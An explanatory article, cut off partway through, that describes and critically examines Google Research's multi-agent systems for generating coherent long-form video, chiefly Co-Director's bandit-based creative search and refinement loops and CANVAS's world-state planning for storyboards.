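# Google Research's Automated Generation of Coherent Long-Form Video

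## What Google published and the problem it addresses

On 24 September 2026, Google Research published *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, a blog post by Google research scientists Yale Song and Yiwen Song. The post presents a system of cooperating AI agents that generates long video stories and keeps them consistent over time. Each agent is a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes in images or video as well as text and answers in text). It has one role in the production and its own instructions and tools. The system is meant to address two faults of existing methods: "identity drift", in which a character or an object changes for no reason between scenes, and "cascading failures", in which an early mistake spoils later work.

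The post links to four papers published between March and May 2026: *VQQA*, *CANVAS*, *Co-Director* and *A²RD*, by Do, Song and colleagues. Sixteen people at Google wrote *Co-Director*, with the two Songs listed first, while *A²RD* is joint work with the National University of Singapore. Song and Song promise "a unified multi-agent framework" in their summary, but each paper describes its own system and tests, so a score from one doesn't apply to the other three.

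The French news site Le Fil IA reported in *Google Research présente un co-réalisateur vidéo IA* (2026) that COLM, a conference on language modelling, had accepted the *Co-Director* paper, and that EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, had accepted the *CANVAS* paper. Software wrote the report from a MarkTechPost article and no human read it before publication, so both acceptances remain unconfirmed.

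### How a model makes a clip

Most video generators of recent years are diffusion models, which make a picture or a video by removing noise step by step. Training starts from real footage. The developers take a video x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε

The number t indicates how far the mixing has gone. As t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until almost only noise remains. The network estimates the noise from the noisy video xₜ, the number t and a text description c of the footage. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² over many videos and all noise levels. Some models use the same idea but estimate a combination of noise and video.

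To make a new clip, the program runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise and the user's text prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until a video is left. Many generators also accept a picture with the prompt and begin the clip from that picture.

The model generates all the frames of a clip together, starting from noise. A mechanism called attention compares patches of each frame with patches of the others, which is how a woman's face in the last frame can match her face in the first. Attention doesn't link separate runs. Each run starts from fresh noise, and two runs share only what the prompt or input picture contains, so two requests for "a baker in a green scarf" will produce two different bakers.

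### Why clips last seconds

Attention is also a large part of why clips are short. If a clip consists of n patches, full attention makes n² comparisons. A clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, and a ten-minute video needs 3,600 times as many as a ten-second one. Developers compress the frames and skip some of the comparisons to reduce this computation, but it still constrains clip length. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, put the normal limit at around ten seconds, or 240 frames, and attribute it to the limits of computation during training. A model trained only on ten-second clips also has no examples from which to learn how a video continues past that length.

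Published limits on video length vary. *Video Is Worth a Thousand Images* (2024), a survey of long video generation, gives up to one minute for OpenAI's Sora, the leading system at that time. Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues' *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation* (2025) puts the best existing methods at 5 to 16 seconds. Clips in Google Vids, Google's video editor for office users, were still in that range in 2026. In June, Gangwar's *Google Vids is making it easier to create longer clips with Veo* (2026) described the typical clip from Google's Veo generator as eight seconds long, with a new "Extend" option that adds eight more. In November, gen-ai.news' *Generate longer AI videos with Omni 1.2 Flash in Google Vids* (2026) gave 15 seconds as the limit for a newer Google model in the same editor. The same models may allow other lengths in other products.

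With eight-second clips, a one-minute video takes 8 clips, a five-minute video 38 and a ten-minute video 75. With 15-second clips, the numbers fall to 4, 20 and 40, which means fewer joins. A story that often cuts between camera positions needs more clips than this.

### From clips to a finished video

The simplest way past the limit is to start each clip from the last frames of the previous one. Xie and colleagues report that this naive chaining leads to abrupt scene changes, unnatural motion and accumulating errors. Each clip repeats the flaws in its starting frames and adds new ones. Those frames also leave out anything no longer in view. If a man has walked out of the picture, they don't show what he looked like, so the model will generate a different person when he returns to the story.

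Most films consist of multiple shots, each a continuous view between two cuts, and somebody has to decide what every shot shows. *Video Is Worth a Thousand Images* says that long video needs more than realistic footage, including planning, storytelling, and continuity in space and time, and proposes a divide-and-conquer approach.

Systems that generate long videos usually divide the work much as a film crew does. A language model turns the user's brief into a script that sets out the characters, setting and events. It or another model breaks the script into a storyboard, an ordered set of shots with a description of the place, people, action and camera for each. An image model then draws a keyframe for every shot, a still that fixes how the shot looks and usually serves as its first frame. The video generator makes each clip from the keyframe and the description. The system then adds speech,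 music and sound effects, unless the generator has already produced them with the picture. Finally, it trims the clips, puts them in order and fits the sound to them.

The keyframes save money because a still takes far less computation to generate than a clip, so a program can compare, reject and redraw stills before generating any motion. The keyframes also give clips from separate runs of the generator something in common. If two keyframes show the same baker, both clips begin with her.

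### What coherence means

A video is coherent when its shots fit together as views of one world and one story. *CANVAS* aims to maintain consistent characters, stable environments and smooth scene transitions, and reports separate results for characters, backgrounds and props. A character has to keep the same face, build, hair and clothes. A door to the left of a window should still be on the left when the camera returns from another angle. Objects need to keep their shape and number and stay where the last scene left them. The plot has to move forward, with later events following from earlier ones.

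If the definition left out the plot, five minutes of the same man on the same chair would satisfy it, since the characters, places and objects would stay consistent. An abstract of the A²RD paper on Google Research's *Yale Song* page calls this sort of failure "content collapse" and pairs it with "feature drift", in which people and surroundings gradually change unintentionally. A system can reduce drift by allowing less to change, but this also limits what can happen in the video.

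Carrying intended changes into later shots matters as much as keeping other details the same. If the baker takes off her wet scarf in one shot, it should stay off in the next, but a checker that only compared pictures would mark the missing scarf as an error.

Coherence is separate from image quality, which concerns sharpness, light and anatomy in single frames, and from smooth motion, which concerns how neighbouring frames of a clip follow one another. Two clips can be flawless in both respects and still show the same coat in different colours. A storyboard of stills can be fully coherent without any motion, and *CANVAS* uses storyboards for its tests.

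A small comparison by Song, Song and colleagues, on the *Co-Director* project page, shows that a system can be better than another on one of these qualities and worse on a different one. Human raters scored advertising videos from two earlier multi-agent systems, MovieAgent and AniMaker, on a scale of 1 to 5. MovieAgent scored higher on preserving the look of the product and brand (3.64 against 3.34) but lower on visual quality (2.31 against 2.50). The gaps are small, each video had five raters, and preserving a product's look is related to consistency between shots but not the same thing.

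A single clip can also fail to follow its prompt. The prompts in *VQQA* include one for three fish and one for a book to the right of a bird. A clip with four fish fails the first prompt. The error becomes a coherence problem when another shot of the same fish shows three.

### Drift, cascades and the search for the faulty step

Suppose a one-minute film in six shots follows Ines, a baker in a green scarf, as she carries a wedding cake through the rain to a party. The storyboard describes her only as "a baker in a scarf". Her scarf is green in the first shot, turquoise in the third, and gone by the fifth, when her hair is also shorter. Each clip looks fine when watched alone, but together they show identity drift, an unplanned change in a character's appearance from shot to shot.

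The terminology varies between papers. *Co-Director* uses both "identity drift" and "semantic drift", and Do and colleagues describe semantic drift over long videos. In *VQQA*, "semantic drift" refers to a prompt moving away from the user's original request as it is repeatedly rewritten.

A cascading failure could start if the script of the same film calls the cake "a sliced-almond cake". The image model misreads the phrase and draws the second shot's keyframe with a slice missing from the cake. The clip begins from that keyframe, so the slice is missing there too. Later keyframes copy the cake from the second shot to keep it consistent. In the sixth shot, the couple raise a knife over a cake that has already been cut, and the ending no longer makes sense. Every step after the bad keyframe worked as intended, but keeping the cake consistent also preserved the error. A pipeline that stores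 how things look therefore also needs some way to check what it stores.

Song and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a slight mistake in the script often grows from step to step until characters no longer look like themselves or the story stops making sense. Their examples are a character's hair changing colour and a product "teleporting between scenes". They blame the linear "waterfall" workflow, in which each stage passes its result to the next and nothing goes back for correction. The abstract of *Co-Director* lists another cause, "independent, handcrafted prompting", which means that people write the instructions for each module separately, so the modules do not adjust to one another. There is no figure on the project page for how often these errors occur, and Song and colleagues are proposing a remedy for them. But Xie and colleagues, who work on the generators themselves,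 also report errors that build up from clip to clip.

The film about Ines takes 16 steps: a script, a storyboard, six keyframes, six clips, a soundtrack and an edit. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, all 16 succeed in 44 percent of attempts. A five-minute film of 38 clips made the same way takes 80 steps, and the success rate drops below 2 percent. With 99 percent reliability per step, it is still only 45 percent. These are not forecasts, because real failures are not independent and many are too slight to matter, but they suggest why a better generator alone would not make long videos reliable.

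Suppose a viewer gives the finished film two points out of ten. No one can tell from the score which of the 16 steps to change. This is the credit assignment problem, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards that may arrive only after a long series of actions. Le Fil IA reports that Google's team applies the term to video production. In the example, the fault becomes obvious in the sixth shot, but its cause is a keyframe four shots earlier, or arguably an adjective in the script.

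Trial and error is a poor way to find the faulty step. Redoing one step to see whether the film improves can mean rerunning many others, and a new script requires rerunning all 15 steps after it. The generators start from fresh random noise each time, so an improvement may be due to chance. Faults can also hide each other, so steps may have to be tested in pairs, and 16 steps make 120 pairs.

A finished video keeps no record of how it was made. Deng (2026) ran into this problem in *WeVisCut* while trying to train an automatic editing model on the decisions behind edited videos. Deng used a four-stage process that works backwards from a video to the probable edits and replays them as a check. It produced more than 130,000 training examples from 3,750 videos. Finding the step that spoiled a video is harder than recovering an editor's decisions, because it also requires some idea of what that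 step should have produced.

A production system can check intermediate results before passing them on, when the cause of a fault is easier to find. It can also make several versions under different settings and compare their scores, which identifies better settings without explaining every fault. The four papers use both ideas at different stages of production.

*VQQA* uses agents to ask questions about what a generated clip shows, then uses the answers to rewrite the prompt for another attempt. *A²RD* generates footage segment by segment, keeping a memory of earlier segments and correcting new ones. *CANVAS* plans in the storyboard how characters, backgrounds and props should carry over from shot to shot, before any footage exists. *Co-Director* covers the whole production, from the brief to the finished video, and searches for a creative direction while a separate loop looks for inconsistencies.

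## Searching for a creative direction: Co-Director

Co-Director makes advertisements from short briefs. Song and colleagues built and tested it on ads because ads combine storytelling with requirements that a judge can check, such as whether the product looks right and the setting suits the intended customers. Its design isn't specific to ads. The user supplies six items (the brand, the product, and the customers' gender, age, location and interest) and pictures of the logo and product. The system makes four complete videos from this brief, trying different creative directions as it goes, and keeps the best one.

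### From the brief to the finished ad

One brief in *Co-Director* is for the Foo-Family, an invented family car with sliding doors. Its customers are women aged 35 to 50 in Osaka who carpool. An orchestrator agent, which manages the other agents, turns the brief into a list of requirements. It also captions each picture and labels its role, such as product, logo or main character.

The orchestrator then obtains a creative direction from a search procedure and writes it into the other agents' instructions. In the first Foo-Family run, the direction was a factual message, scenes from everyday life, and a bright, energetic style. The orchestrator therefore asked for a script about the sliding doors, seating and safety frame; pictures in white, soft blue and silver; and fast cuts with quick camera movements. One agent writes all these instructions because the script, pictures and motion might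 not fit together if each agent interpreted "bright and energetic" for itself.

The pre-production agent plans the video in four steps. First, it expands the requirements into a creative brief that includes details of the customers' culture and surroundings. Second, it uses the brief to write a storyline, which sets out the plot, action and pacing scene by scene. Third, it generates pictures of any characters, props and places that the user hasn't supplied. For a character, it chooses clothes that suit the story and combines views from several angles into one reference picture. Finally, it turns the storyline into a storyboard that gives the length of each scene and lists the characters and objects in it.

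Three agents handle production. The keyframe agent draws the first frame of each scene from the storyboard and the reference pictures, and the video agent uses a generator to turn each keyframe into a clip. The audio agent makes one voiceover and one piece of music for the whole ad. A post-production agent then joins the clips in storyboard order and adds the audio.

In the tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the writing and judging, Nano Banana Pro made the images, Veo 3.1 made the clips, and two further Google models made the speech and music. Co-Director leaves these models unchanged and controls them through their instructions.

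A model judge scores the finished ad. The search procedure uses some of the scores to choose the next creative direction, and the system repeats the whole production. After four runs, it returns the video with the highest score for overall quality.

### Correcting the storyline and the keyframes

Co-Director checks for errors at two points in each run. A language model checks the storyline before the storyboard is made, and a vision-language model checks the keyframes before any clips are made. Each model gives up to 20 points on each of five criteria, explains the faults and rewrites the prompt to fix them. If the total is below a threshold, the responsible agent tries again with the new prompt. Each loop allows at most three retries and returns the best attempt, which may still be below the threshold.

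The criteria for a storyline are its opening, plot, use of the product, emotional effect and match with the brief. Song and colleagues give the example of the AlphaFoo-Desk, which, despite its name, is a spherical computer chassis. The first storyline presented it as a motorized standing desk that adjusts to the right height for a video editor in Burbank. The checking model pointed out the error, and in the second version a glowing sphere finishes rendering the editor's video. Without the correction, the storyboard, keyframes and clips would all have advertised the wrong product, much as the "sliced-almond cake" in the script spoiled the ending of the film about Ines.

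The vision-language model evaluates the keyframes as one sequence so it can detect identity drift. In another example, an ad was set in a converted garage. The first keyframe showed a young woman with brown hair, while the last two showed an older woman with grey hair. The setting also changed from the garage to a sterile laboratory and then to an office with glass walls. The model described both faults, and the next sequence corrected them. The keyframe agent redraws only the frames the model flagged, so correcting one scene doesn't alter the others.

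Neither loop checks the clips, so if a car door melts into the bodywork as it slides open, Co-Director doesn't regenerate that clip. The judge can give the finished ad a lower score, but a better version has to come from another run.

### Choosing a direction with a multi-armed bandit

The refinement loops can improve a dramatic ad or a factual one, but they can't show which of the two would work better. Developers usually improve a neural network by calculating how a small change to each of its weights would affect the result. That calculation doesn't work across Co-Director's chain of separate models, which exchange text and pictures. The search therefore treats the production process as a black box, changing a few settings at the top, running the whole process and using the final scores to choose the next settings.

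This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose average payouts are unknown. To win as much as possible, the gambler has to divide the pulls between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and others that might pay better (exploration). In Co-Director, an arm is a creative choice, a pull is one complete production run, and the reward is a score from the model judge.

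The choices lie on three axes:

- **Creative strategy** is what the ad tries to communicate. An informational ad presents useful features, a transformational ad appeals to feelings or a way of life, and a comparative ad sets the product against a competitor or the usual alternative.
- **Narrative mode** is how the ad delivers its message. The analytical mode makes an argument without a story, the vignette mode shows moments from everyday life, and narrative drama takes characters through a conflict to its resolution.
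- **Aesthetic archetype** is how the ad looks and sounds. "Clarity/Energy" means bright light, fast cuts and quick music. "Cinematic Premium" has deep shadows, slow camera work and an orchestra. "Minimalist Focus" uses plain, bright backgrounds and tiny movements, while "Kinetic Grit" uses low light, a handheld or drone camera and electronic music.

Trying each of the 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations once would take 36 complete runs. Co-Director instead keeps a separate average for each of the 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 values. The judge gives every video three scores from 0 to 100, one for each axis, so each run updates three averages. Four runs are enough to try all ten values.

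Co-Director chooses values with UCB1, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. Its rule, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets it out, is to choose the arm i with the largest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here x̄ᵢ is the average reward from arm i so far, nᵢ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen that arm, and t is the total number of choices. The square root is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the algorithm chooses the arm more often. Adding the bonus to the average gives an upper confidence bound, a plausible upper limit for the arm's true average. UCB1 picks the arm with the highest bound, so it judges each arm on what *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an "optimistic, yet statistically plausible" view.

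UCB1 normally begins by trying every arm once to get a first estimate, as *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains. Co-Director adds a "warm start" to avoid expensive runs on unsuitable directions. Before the first run, a language model estimates how well each value will do, based on the product and the customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how one update works. Suppose the language model's estimates for the three creative strategies are 70 for informational, 60 for transformational and 50 for comparative. The standard formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so these become 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Song and colleagues don't specify how much weight the estimates carry. If each counts as one earlier run, all three strategies have the same bonus and the search picks the informational one. The judge gives the resulting ad 50 for its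 strategy. The average for the informational strategy falls to (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60, and the values for the second run are:

| Strategy | Average | Tries | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 0.60 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.78 |
| Transformational | 0.60 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.27 |
| Comparative | 0.50 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.17 |

The search moves on to the transformational strategy. The same video would also update one narrative mode and one aesthetic, each with its own score.

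In this example, the bonus matters more than the reward. Even a perfect score of 100 would have raised the informational total to only 2.03, and the search would still have switched. To be chosen twice in a row, a strategy would need an average score 49 points higher than its rivals', or 42 points higher under the version of the formula in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which has a smaller bonus. The three Foo-Family runs in *Co-Director* fit this pattern, since each uses a new value on every axis. The second is a slow, shadowy ad that argues for the car as a source of composure, and the third is a small drama about a driver who can't open ordinary car doors far enough in a tight space. If a search continues this way, the fourth run is the first to repeat a strategy or narrative mode, and it still tries a new aesthetic, so a four-run search is mostly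 exploration.

### Results on invented products

Song and colleagues created a benchmark called GenAD-Bench to test the system. It has 50 fictional brands with four products each, and pairs each of the 200 products with two groups of customers, for a total of 400 scenarios. One group fits the usual stereotype for the product and the other goes against it. The products fall into 24 categories, from food to industrial equipment, and the scenarios use 183 locations. Because the brands are fictional, a generator can't rely on memorized advertisements for them.

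Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions and Nano Banana Pro drew the logos and products. People checked the pictures and had about 15 percent of the product images regenerated. Of the 400 scenarios, 200 were for developing the system and 200 for validation. All the published results come from the validation set, which includes 40 scenarios with kinds of product that don't appear in the development set. Song and colleagues describe the dataset as open, but the *Co-Director* project page still listed it as "Coming Soon" in June 2026.

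Each ad in the tests had four shots and lasted 12 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro scored each one from 0 to 100 on how faithfully it showed the product and logo, how well it suited the customers, how persuasive it was, and its visual quality. None of these scores directly measures consistency between shots.

| System | Product and logo | Fit with customers | Marketing appeal | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
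| Co-Director, four runs | 82.1 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 81.4 |
| Random search, four runs | 77.0 | 85.8 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 75.7 |
| Base pipeline, one run | 68.5 | 78.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 | 68.5 |
| MovieAgent | 61.2 | 81.3 | 66.4 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 65.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 60.0 | 80.8 | 63.2 | 50.5 | 63.6 |

The video generators in the table, Wan 2.6 and Veo 3.1, received the brief directly. MovieAgent used Gemini 3 Pro to write its scripts and the same video generator as Co-Director. The base pipeline is Co-Director without refinement or search. "Random search" makes four videos with randomly chosen creative directions.

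Co-Director's base pipeline is only 3.2 points ahead of MovieAgent and 3.5 ahead of Wan 2.6, so most of Co-Director's lead comes from the parts that check and repeat the work. Song and colleagues compare Co-Director's four attempts with a single pass of Veo 3.1. They don't report a score for the best of four Veo videos, which would show how much of the 17.8-point lead over Veo comes from having more attempts.

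Random search is a fairer comparison because it also has four attempts. It improves on the base pipeline by 7.2 points, and Co-Director adds another 5.7. It is unclear whether random search includes the refinement loops, but it probably does, because the bandit without those loops averaged only 69.4 in a separate experiment, well below random search. If so, the 7.2 points come from refinement and picking the best of four attempts, and the other 5.7 come from the bandit and the warm start together.

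People also preferred Co-Director's ads. In human ratings across 50 scenarios, it averaged 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for Veo 3.1, 3.59 for the generator Kling 3.0 Omni, 3.48 for Wan 2.6 and 3.22 for MovieAgent. It also had the highest rating on all four measures. The human raters scored Veo highest among the rivals, while the model judge scored it below both MovieAgent and Wan. The published ratings don't cover random search or the base pipeline, so they support the system as a whole but don't show whether the bandit helps.

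### Do separate rewards solve the credit assignment problem?

Song and colleagues claim that the bandit "analytically bypasses the credit assignment problem" because separate rewards reveal which creative choices made a video succeed or fail. Identifying those choices is a narrower problem than finding the production step that caused a fault. If the bandit controlled the film about Ines, it would respond to the spoiled cake by changing the message, the storytelling or the lighting, even though a bad keyframe caused the damage. Only the refinement loops check for such errors. The judge is also instructed to identify the stage most at fault (storyline, image or video), but the description of the search doesn't include any use for the answer.

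For the creative choices themselves, the argument rests on three premises:

1. The judge can tell whether a creative choice was good separately from how well the system carried it out.
2. Each axis contributes to the result independently of the other two.
3. Four runs are enough to find good values.

Some evidence comes from an ablation study, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system. Its scores are averages over the four GenAD-Bench measures.

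| Storyline refinement | Keyframe refinement | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full bandit | 79.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Bandit without warm start | 77.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Bandit with a single reward | 76.4 |
| No | Yes | Full bandit | 74.0 |
| Yes | No | Full bandit | 71.5 |
| No | No | Full bandit | 69.4 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 68.2 |
| No | No | None | 67.2 |

**Strategy and execution.** Replacing the three separate rewards with one overall quality score lowered the average by 2.6 points. This suggests that the separate rewards contain some useful information, but it doesn't show that they distinguish strategy from execution. The largest fall, 5.0 points, was in how faithfully the ads showed the product and logo, which has more to do with execution than with the choice of message.

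The judge's instructions also contradict the premise. The judge must assess whether "the choice itself" was effective, but must also keep the strategy scores "directionally consistent" with the execution scores, so an ad with poor coherence has to lose points for its strategy too. A good strategy can get a low score because the video generator happened to produce a bad clip, and with only four runs, the system may not try it again.

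None of the ablations tests the assumption that the axes are independent, meaning that a good strategy stays good whatever the narrative mode and aesthetic. The single-reward version changes the scores that the bandit receives but keeps this assumption. An informational message, for example, might suit an analytical ad but not a drama. If the search first tried it in a drama, the informational strategy would receive a low average score that reflected the combination rather than the strategy itself.

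The orchestrator makes such interactions more likely because it blends the three choices into one direction. In the second Foo-Family run, it combined an emotional strategy with an analytical mode and output a direction for a "logical manifesto" that would evoke composure. The same strategy in a drama would have produced a very different script. One could test this directly by generating all 36 combinations for a few products and checking how well the ten separate averages predict the results.

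With four runs, removing the warm start lowered the average by 1.7 points, so the language model's initial estimates appear to help a little. They may also explain much of the bandit's early advantage. In an experiment with ten runs, Song and colleagues found that Co-Director, unlike random search, produced high-quality results from the first run, before the bandit had received any rewards to learn from.

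They also report that random search improved more steadily over the ten runs, while Co-Director soon reached a plateau, which they call a "local optimum". They argue that the bandit saves computation because it gets good results sooner. This is reasonable when each run means generating a complete video, but it doesn't settle which method to use when there is enough computation for more runs.

The theory behind UCB1 concerns long series of choices, so it doesn't settle the matter. By the formula in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, an inferior arm needs at least 6 ln T / Δ² tries before the algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the best one, where T is the total number of rounds and Δ is the difference between their average rewards. For a difference of 10 points out of 100, that is more than 800 tries, even if T is only four. The formula allows for rewards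 that jump between 0 and 1, and a judge's scores probably vary less, so fewer tries may be enough. Co-Director also only needs to produce one good video, not identify the best strategy. But four runs can't isolate "exactly" which strategies led to success, contrary to what Song and colleagues claim.

Comparing random search with the bandit without a warm start would come closer to showing whether learning from the rewards helps. Random search averages 75.7 and the bandit 77.3, but these averages come from different experiments, which give different scores for the same system. The full system, with four runs and both refinement loops, scores 81.4 in the main results and 79.0 in the ablations. The version without refinement or search scores 68.5 in the main results and 67.2 in the ablations. *Co-Director* doesn't explain either difference.

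The ablations may have used fewer scenarios, or the researchers may have regenerated the videos and got slightly different results. If they used fewer scenarios, the ablation scores are still comparable with one another. If they regenerated the videos, the 2.4-point difference between two tests of the same system suggests that the effects of the warm start (1.7) and the separate rewards (2.6) could be due to chance. The published tables have no margins of error to help decide between these explanations.

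Combining refinement with search has the largest effect in the ablations. Refinement alone adds 1.0 point to the baseline of 67.2 and the bandit alone adds 2.2, but together they add 11.8, compared with the 3.2 expected if their benefits simply added up. Song and colleagues call the baseline "single-pass", so the versions without the bandit probably make one video while the others make four. If so, the bandit's gain includes the benefit of choosing the best of four videos, which random search also has.

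Refinement may remove enough errors to reveal the differences between creative directions, which would give the judge better videos to choose from and the bandit more reliable rewards. But then refinement should also improve a single run by more than one point. Refinement may instead greatly improve some videos and do little for others, in which case it would help mainly when the system can keep the best one. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

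With the bandit in place, removing keyframe refinement lowers the overall score by 7.5 points, and removing storyline refinement lowers it by 5.0. The score for product and logo falls by 9.8 points without the keyframe loop, compared with 5.8 without the storyline loop. This supports the use of joint checks on the keyframes, at least for keeping a product's appearance the same. Without storyline refinement, marketing appeal falls the most of the four measures, by 6.3 points, and fit with customers falls the least, by 2.4. These results only partly support Song and colleagues' claim that storyline refinement mainly helps with marketing appeal and fit with customers.

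### Stories beyond advertising, and the length of the tests

Song and colleagues also tested parts of Co-Director on ViStoryBench-Lite, a benchmark for illustrating stories. Each task supplies a script for every shot and reference pictures of the characters, and the system must produce a series of still images. The researchers therefore left out the script and video modules and used only the keyframe agent, the refinement loop and the bandit. They compared the results with four other multi-agent systems from the benchmark's leaderboard.

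Co-Director scored highest for matching the style of the reference pictures (0.499, against 0.346 for MovieAgent) and for keeping the style consistent between images (0.743, against 0.661 for MMStoryAgent). It also matched the reference characters most closely (0.499, against 0.433 for MovieAgent). Song and colleagues claim it scored highest for keeping characters consistent between images as well, but their table gives Co-Director 0.593 and MMStoryAgent 0.598. AniMaker, another earlier system, ties with Co-Director, so Co-Director has no advantage on the measure most relevant to identity drift.

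On average, Co-Director followed the scripts slightly better than AniMaker (3.166 against 3.128), mainly because of its camera work and its handling of local details. It scored lower than other systems on several other measures. Its images ranked fourth of five for aesthetic quality and were less varied than MovieAgent's. It also ranked fourth for showing the right number of characters, scoring 66.2 against 79.1 for the leader, Vlogger.

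Song and colleagues reply that a measure of variety conflicts with consistency, and that extra people in the background make a busy city more realistic. The point about variety is fair, but the extra people are harder to justify when the script specifies who is present, because an unexpected figure can confuse the story and may have to reappear in the next shot. It's also unclear how much the agents contributed to the better scores, since Song and colleagues don't say in their description of this test whether the other systems used the same image generator.

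The benchmark broadens the range of stories, but it doesn't test longer videos, because its output is stills. The video results all come from the 12-second ads, whose scenes average three seconds, so a whole ad is shorter than a single 15-second clip in Google Vids. The ads do test whether a product and a character stay the same across several cuts, which a single continuous clip would not. But if the scenes are equally long, a character who leaves after the first and returns in the fourth is away for only six seconds.

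A ten-minute film with scenes of the same length would need 200 keyframes instead of four. Co-Director's checking model would have to compare all of them at once or in groups, and Song and colleagues don't test either method. The search would also take more computation, since every new creative direction means producing the whole film again.

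## Keeping a record of the story's world: CANVAS

A team from Google and the University of Maryland built CANVAS to produce storyboards. CANVAS first plans how the characters, places and objects change over the whole story. It then keeps reference pictures of them in memory and looks up only the ones each shot needs. It draws and checks one picture at a time, whereas Co-Director checks all its keyframes together.

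### World state and image history

A common way to keep a storyboard consistent is to have the image model draw each shot from a description plus either the previous frame or a few older frames that seem relevant. Another way is to keep an explicit world state, which records what each character is wearing, where the shot takes place, and where each object is and what condition it is in. Story events change these facts, and the facts that hold at a given shot determine what the picture should show.

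The two can disagree, because a picture shows only what was in view at one moment. In a test from *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a woman drops a green apple into an open cardboard box, and the apple is out of sight by the last frame. In the next prompt, she is to tilt the box towards the camera. An empty box would have left much the same last frame, so a generator that continues from that frame has no way to determine whether the apple should be there. In symbols, two earlier videos Vᵃ and Vᵇ can have M(Vᵃ) ≈ M(Vᵇ) but Sᵃ ≠ Sᵇ, where M(V) is the set of images a video leaves the generator and S is the true state.

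Giving a generator more pictures of earlier events helped only slightly in tests by Miao and colleagues. They ran 200 tests of this kind and scored each result against a checklist, giving zero to any video that never revealed the hidden fact. StoryMem, a generator with a store of past keyframes, scored 43.9 out of 100, and 45.2 when the researchers gave it keyframes covering the whole earlier event. Their own system, StateAgent, scored 69.3. It writes down the current state, updates it from the new prompt, and draws the intended last frame before generating the clip. The true gap may be smaller, because the systems use different video models and StateAgent uses the same vision-language model that judges the results. Adding only StateAgent's written state to a plain generator's prompt raised that generator's score from 32.5 to 55.8.

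Words leave out much of what an image model needs, since thousands of dresses fit the phrase "a blue dress". *What Comes Next?* (2026), a test of how well models produce the next scene of a story, compared two related image models. The one that was given the current picture kept better continuity than the one that received the story state only as text. CANVAS uses both a written plan and a store of pictures.

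### The global plan

CANVAS starts from a list of shot descriptions, s₁ to s_T. Before drawing anything, a language model reads the whole list and produces a plan with three mappings:

- C(c, t) gives the appearance of character c in shot t.
- L(sₜ) gives the location of shot t.
- O(o, t) gives the state of object o in shot t.

The planner keeps a separate timeline for each character and object. A character's timeline has one label per shot, such as "blue_curator_jacket" or "not_present", and the label stays the same until a change appears in the story. An object's timeline also records who is carrying it, if anyone. The planner distinguishes an object that is missing from one that exists but is out of view, such as the apple in the box. It also groups shots by location, so a gallery in the first shot and the same gallery eight shots later share one label.

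Reading the whole story in advance also lets the planner prepare a room for later events. In an example from *CANVAS*, Santa Claus writes in a book in his workshop, and a later shot needs a fireplace, so the planner includes the fireplace in the first view of the room. Otherwise, the first picture would lack a fireplace and the background would have to change abruptly in the later shot. A system that relies on earlier frames can't avoid this problem, because those frames contain nothing about future events.

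All of this depends on how the planner interprets the text. If it gave the gallery two different labels, the memory would treat it as two rooms. The researchers acknowledge that their system depends on reliably extracting characters, places and objects, and that it may fail on ambiguous or very abstract stories.

### Finding reference pictures for a shot

The memory holds anchor images, which are stored pictures of characters, locations and objects, along with every finished frame. For each shot, CANVAS assembles a set of anchors Aₜ and gives it to the image model with the description. The set depends on how the shot relates to the earlier ones:

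- If the shot continues the previous scene, Aₜ contains the previous frame and the character anchors. The previous frame preserves the layout of the room, the camera direction and where people are standing.
- If the story returns to a known location, Aₜ contains the stored picture of that location and the character anchors.
- If the location is new, Aₜ contains only the character anchors, and the image model invents the place from the description.

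A close-up or a new angle within the same scene counts as a continuation, even if an object has changed. A return after another scene counts as a revisit. The detailed algorithm also adds a stored picture of any object that has appeared before.

If a character's appearance, including their clothes, is the same as in the previous shot, CANVAS uses the most recent picture of them as the character anchor. If their appearance has changed, it uses a canonical picture, the original reference for that character with that appearance. ViStoryBench-Lite supplies the canonical pictures. For the other two test sets, the researchers generated them from written descriptions.

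A single picture of a location shows it from one side, so when the camera turns round, the image model has to invent the opposite wall. In *Any Time, Any Space*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with ATAS, a system that reconstructs each place as a 3D cloud of points from the generated clips and renders it from the new camera position before making the next shot. In tests of returning to a known place, ATAS produced pictures closer to the target images than those of seven other methods, which did not include CANVAS. Its lead over the best of them was modest (15.97 against 15.26 on PSNR, a measure of pixel similarity).

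### Choosing a picture and updating the memory

The image model draws several candidates from the same description and set of anchors. The researchers found that three candidates gave the best balance between quality and computation. A vision-language model then checks each one with questions based on the plan, such as whether Lena is wearing the right clothes and whether the display case is empty. It scores the action, characters, background and objects from 1 to 5 each, and CANVAS keeps the candidate with the highest average.

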